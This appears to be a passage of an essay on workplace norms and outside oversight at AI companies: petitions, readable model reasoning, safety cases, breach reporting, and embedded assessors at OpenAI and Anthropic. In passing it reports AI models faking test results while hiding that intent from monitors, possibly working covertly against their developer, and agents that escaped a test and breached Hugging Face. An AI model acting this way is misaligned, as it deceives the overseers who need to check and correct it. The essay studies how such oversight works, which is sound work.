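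If the code survives because officers don't know how many of their colleagues reject it, Granovetter's model gives some grounds for hope. An officer who learns that four in five reject it may be willing to speak up after fewer of them have. But she could be right to expect the cold shoulder, because a few determined colleagues are enough to impose it. That threat is serious in police work, where she may one day need those colleagues to come quickly when she calls for help.

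### What separates the two kinds

A pilot's duty to speak up and a police officer's duty to keep quiet are equally strong and sincerely felt. Both depend on mutual expectations, and recruits learn both from respected older colleagues. Officers on patrol and pilots in a cockpit also trust each other with their lives, so close teamwork doesn't explain why their duties differ.

A better guide is who suffers when someone stays silent. An occupation whose members share the danger has a selfish reason to want warnings. An airline first officer who doesn't mention that fuel is low will be in the crash. Nuclear companies shared the danger less directly, since an accident at one plant could have ruined them all. When a police officer keeps quiet about a beating, the victim bears the harm, while speaking up would hurt the officer and his partner. Surgeons, police officers and software testers mostly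 don't share the danger, so they need outsiders who can inspect their work or a licensing body willing to act against its own members.

Another useful test is whether members could explain the norm to the people it affects. An airline can tell passengers that its first officers must challenge the captain, but a police force could not tell the public that officers cover for one another. The "musketeers" at Furness could not have told bereaved parents that they had coordinated their answers. INPO is a harder case because it kept its grades private, but it could openly defend that secrecy as a way to get candid answers, and it let the regulator see its reports.

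The same occupation can easily hold norms of both kinds. Ardley's testers refuse to sign for a test they haven't seen, which protects patients. They might also think it rude to question another tester's signature. That would seem like ordinary courtesy, but if a tester signed carelessly, patients would depend on a colleague being willing to question the signature.

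## Professional norms at AI companies

AI developers have no professional council that can bar them from practising, and inspectors from rival firms don't visit their laboratories every year or two. People in the industry have still tried to agree on how a responsible colleague should behave. How much each set of norms can achieve depends on what it requires of individuals, who would notice a breach, and whether their bosses or friends could make exceptions.

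### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026 staff of rival AI companies signed a joint letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed counted 394 OpenAI employees who had signed a petition, apparently this letter. OpenAI had more than 3,000 employees by mid-2025, according to Thubron's *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. Unless the company had shrunk since, the signatories were at most about 13% of its staff, or under 7% if it had doubled in size. By comparison, about nine in ten OpenAI employees signed the 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return.

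Signing takes some courage but doesn't commit anyone to doing anything afterwards. An employee who reads the list of signatories learns that hundreds of colleagues think the industry should slow down, but she doesn't see any of them working differently. A signatory can speed up the next training run without breaking a promise.

The list could still make other actions easier. A tester who would object to a launch only if 100 colleagues shared her worries now has some reason to think they do. But people tend to recruit their friends, so the signatories may be concentrated in a few teams. If most of the 394 are in safety teams, the letter is weak evidence of what the engineers who train the models would support.

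### Keeping models' reasoning readable

The cross-company effort to keep models' written reasoning readable has more definite requirements for engineers. If a model writes in its reasoning that it will fake a test result, and the engineer training it penalises that sentence, the model may learn to leave the sentence out and fake the result anyway. OpenAI researchers reported this effect in March 2025. Engineers therefore have to avoid penalising such sentences. They also have to avoid designs that let a model reason in a form people can't read.

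In a July 2025 position paper, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and researchers from several rival companies recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them in decisions about training and release.

AI companies keep their training methods secret, so normally only a company's own engineers would notice a breach of the norm. Managers can also weaken the norm without openly rejecting it. For example, they might call a model's reasoning readable because it is still in English, even if it no longer includes what matters.

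Each company has a reason to abandon the norm, because a less readable design may produce a stronger model. Suppose a company will keep to the norm if it sees at least a 40% chance that all three of its main rivals will do the same. If it thinks each rival is 80% likely to comply, the chance that all three will is 0.8³, or 51%, so it complies too. If a newspaper report then lowers its estimate for one rival to 60%, the chance falls to 38%, and the company abandons the norm even though it trusts the other two as much as before.

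### Safety cases before large training runs

OpenAI wants developers to have a safety case, an argument that a system is safe, before a large training run continues. Whoever signs it endorses specific claims, which a colleague or an investigator can later compare with what happened.

British industry has used safety cases for decades. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended safety cases for every offshore installation, and the government made them compulsory.

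Safety cases can become a formality. A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

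A safety case for an AI model could fail in the same way if its readers already believe the conclusion or would find it awkward to question the author. OpenAI has agreed to show some safety case documentation to Transluce, an outside research organisation, so at least one reader's job will not depend on the people who wrote it.

### Reporting a breach of the safety framework

In October 2024 Anthropic promised to let staff anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but those about the officer can go to the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

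Employees are supposed to use the reporting channel even when the person responsible for a breach is a friend. If an employee doesn't, probably only colleagues who also saw the breach will know that she didn't report it. The person who receives the report may also have a stake in it. At Anthropic, the officer who receives such reports helps to approve the company's assessments of its own models, so an engineer who reports that a model has crossed a danger threshold may be telling him that he approved a mistake. It is unclear whether that report concerns his conduct and should go to the board, or concerns the model and should go to him.

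The lapses Anthropic has published so far are small, such as tests that finished three days late. There may have been no serious ones, or people may not have reported them, as can happen with medication errors on a hospital ward.

### The promise of embedded assessors

An outside assessor working inside an AI company could notice breaches that employees miss or keep to themselves. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such assessors. thezvi reports that Altman responded by pledging the same for OpenAI, with employee-level access.

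Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) set out what such access was for. Assessors would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to employees, which would let them check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic added that no standards yet existed for what assessors should see or how they should report it.

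This would be a large change from earlier practice. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

The companies were reluctant to give up that control. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. That is normal for security flaws, because early publication can help attackers, but a company could also use the time to prepare excuses. In October Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's own proposals for dealing with the general problem included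 private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four are organisations that study the safety or inner workings of AI models:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
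| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | A wider study of monitoring still awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's terms are the clearest on how staff can talk to an assessor. Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. If OpenAI has not approved her in advance, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with her, according to *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' repost of an NPR story. Apollo can publish what she told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently,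 for example from monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The need for approval could discourage people who would have spoken in private. If ten people know about the monitor and each would tell an assessor privately with probability 0.2, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. Now suppose that OpenAI has approved only three of them, and that having to involve the company reduces the probability for the other seven to 0.05. The chance that Apollo hears about the monitor is then

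$$1 - 0.8^3 \times 0.95^7 \approx 0.64$$

OpenAI would not need to forbid anyone from talking.

The assessors also have no access to Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. This is a serious limit, because everything at the company ran on Slack, according to a former employee quoted by Thubron who received only about ten emails during his year there. The assessors will see the documents that teams prepare for others but miss most of the arguments behind them. But if staff knew that an outsider could read their messages, they would probably move their frankest conversations somewhere else.

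Explaining the company's approach, an OpenAI spokesperson said that no standards exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking its safety claims. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI also tied the programme to the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that it and five other companies signed in September.

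Caution is reasonable when a company first lets outsiders near its most valuable secrets, and the terms are better than METR's in June. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But this doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-level access two months earlier. Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni said that while he still worked at OpenAI, he heard assessors negotiating over small improvements and asked colleagues why the assessors needed to negotiate at all after Altman's pledge. He said nobody had a good answer. Both men have a dispute with the company, but the published terms support them on this point.

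Other critics focused on OpenAI's control over the assessments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. According to Apollo's announcement, OpenAI can also withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check the magazine's claims, but critics who are not suing OpenAI made similar ones. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees.

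thezvi made what is probably the most important objection, that none of the four studies checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An assessor may discover that a model misbehaves without learning that a manager shortened the tests or left a sceptical colleague out of a meeting. Transluce may get closer in 2027, when OpenAI intends to give it information on how test results affect release decisions.

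### How far Anthropic has kept its commitment

Anthropic has gone further, though with only one assessor. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

Anthropic's terms differ from OpenAI's mainly in how employees can talk with METR's team. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. An engineer can therefore raise a worry in casual conversation, which is how many warnings start. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture remain off limits.

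Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions. The company's other assessors have fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, needs approval before it publishes anything.

Anthropic compared giving independent researchers employee-level access to regulators placing examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, replied in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that big banks get teams of examiners, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is right that six people can't read everything, but they can choose what to read, and employees who know that an assessor might open any file have some reason to write every file honestly.

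The best evidence so far of what an assessor can achieve comes from METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The study began before Amodei's commitment, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described it as separate from that commitment in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person.

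On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

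METR was therefore willing to contradict its host in public. It also does not seem to have found what it expected. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt, who has since joined METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's criticism may also have influenced Anthropic. METR's reports came out between the stock-market filing in which Anthropic said it might be nearing its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress and the one in which it said it had reached it. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, had said after reading the group's report that the threshold already looked crossed. The timing suggests that METR hastened the change, although McCandlish had already said that Anthropic was preparing its own analysis.

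However, readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the danger. That is a real risk, but the argument is also convenient for a company with secrets to protect. The terms of this study let Anthropic redact anything that was not public. Reports under the October terms should contain more, unless Anthropic defines its narrow categories broadly.

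### Who pays the assessor

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, though they give it free use of their models. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably displease Anthropic without running short of money. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will also assess Anthropic, but Anthropic is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

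An experiment in India suggests that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. Factories in Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors usually reported levels just below the legal limit. For a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, so repeat measurements would catch fewer false reports at Anthropic. But a common fund and random assignment would at least stop a company from choosing an assessor it expects to be lenient.

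### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants and airports

David Robinson doubts that any single check can make up for the way OpenAI works. He says he led the writing of the safety reports for its major launches, and he resigned after three and a half years. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays TechCrunch's account of the essay.

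Robinson argued that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing products, looking for problems and improving its safeguards afterwards. This guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Yet he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. He thought the company would not change without stronger incentives from outside, because he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider large reforms.

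OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He added that it was strengthening the security of its research and testing environments, monitoring models earlier in training, and expanding its work with outside evaluators.

OpenAI's pauses that summer support his first point. The breach of Hugging Face supports Robinson, because a team noticed weeks before the attack that the agents had escaped, and the test continued. A nuclear operator would want the alarm to stop the test automatically, or at least to reach someone obliged to stop it. Pusateri's reply didn't address the claim about experience. Robinson's only evidence for that claim is whom he had met in a company of thousands, but he wrote its launch safety reports, so he should have met people with such experience if they had much influence on safety.

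The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is less helpful in showing how AI companies could build effective layers of safeguards. Both industries learned partly by trial and error. After crashes, airlines changed how crews communicate, and nuclear companies began to inspect one another after Three Mile Island. They could add layers because they had learned from accidents which failures to expect. AI developers know much less about how their models might fail, so they could build several careful layers against the wrong danger. This is a reason to move slowly, as Robinson wants, but bringing in experienced people from reactors or airports would not be enough to make the layers effective.

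### A profession without a licence

American law generally requires a licensed engineer to approve the design of a public bridge. If she refuses, her employer can replace her, but the replacement also needs a licence and could lose it by approving a dangerous design. Both engineers therefore have a reason, which their employer can't remove, to refuse a dangerous design. Testers at AI companies don't need a licence, so a company can replace one who won't sign off with anyone who will.

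Attempts to license software engineers have had little success. In 2013 American licensing boards introduced a professional exam in software engineering, and dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it. Employers did not require a licence, so few engineers had a reason to get one. A law that required a licensed tester's signature before a large training run would give testers a reason. Licensing would also need an examining body that knew what a competent test looks like, and experts still disagree about that for the most dangerous capabilities.

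### Shares in the company

Many AI developers own shares in the company whose products they might need to delay. A tester with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000 if a delay lowered the share price by 2%. If launching on time carried a 1% chance of an incident that lowered the price by 30%, her expected loss would be only $15,000. Assuming the delay would prevent the incident, she would come out ahead financially by delaying only if the chance of an incident were above about 7%.

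Her shares give her some interest in safety, much as nuclear companies depended on one another's standards. But she can lose no more than the shares are worth, however many people an incident harms. Anthropic says that assessors shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. This rule would be harder to apply to its own testers, because they would earn much less than the engineers they work with unless the company paid them more in cash.

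### A few employers and a small community

People who build advanced AI often move between the same few companies. Korbak worked at Anthropic before OpenAI, and Jacob Coxon worked at both before he resigned in protest. Such moves can spread good habits, and an employee who could easily find another job has less to fear from her boss, but she has more to fear if her boss's friends run the other companies. A tester who wants to work on the most capable models may have only three or four possible employers, while a doctor who annoys one hospital can apply to hundreds of others.

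Assessors come from the same community as the people they assess. Balesni helped found Apollo Research, which is now assessing OpenAI, the company that dismissed him. His former colleagues at Apollo may be harder on OpenAI for his sake, or they may make a special effort to seem fair. According to a report by *The Information* that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, another assessor, for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI might try again, which gives Goodfire a financial reason to stay on good terms with it.

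None of these ties proves that an assessment will be biased, and some are useful because people who have worked in a lab know what to ask. OpenAI's protocols include "cool off" periods and disclosure of conflicts. Similarly, since 2002 American law has barred an audit firm from auditing a listed company if one of the company's top finance executives worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year.

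Waiting periods don't prevent friendships from forming during an assessment. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim interviewed staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which had examiners working inside large banks. He found that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, and one person told him they had seen this happen within three weeks. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at American reactors, normally moves them to another site after seven years at most.

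Companies could also look for assessors outside the AI safety community. Accenture's staff have fewer friends in that community, but the firm earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI. Retired nuclear inspectors or air accident investigators would have neither conflict of interest. They would need months to learn how a training run works, though, and would probably learn it from the engineers they were supposed to check.
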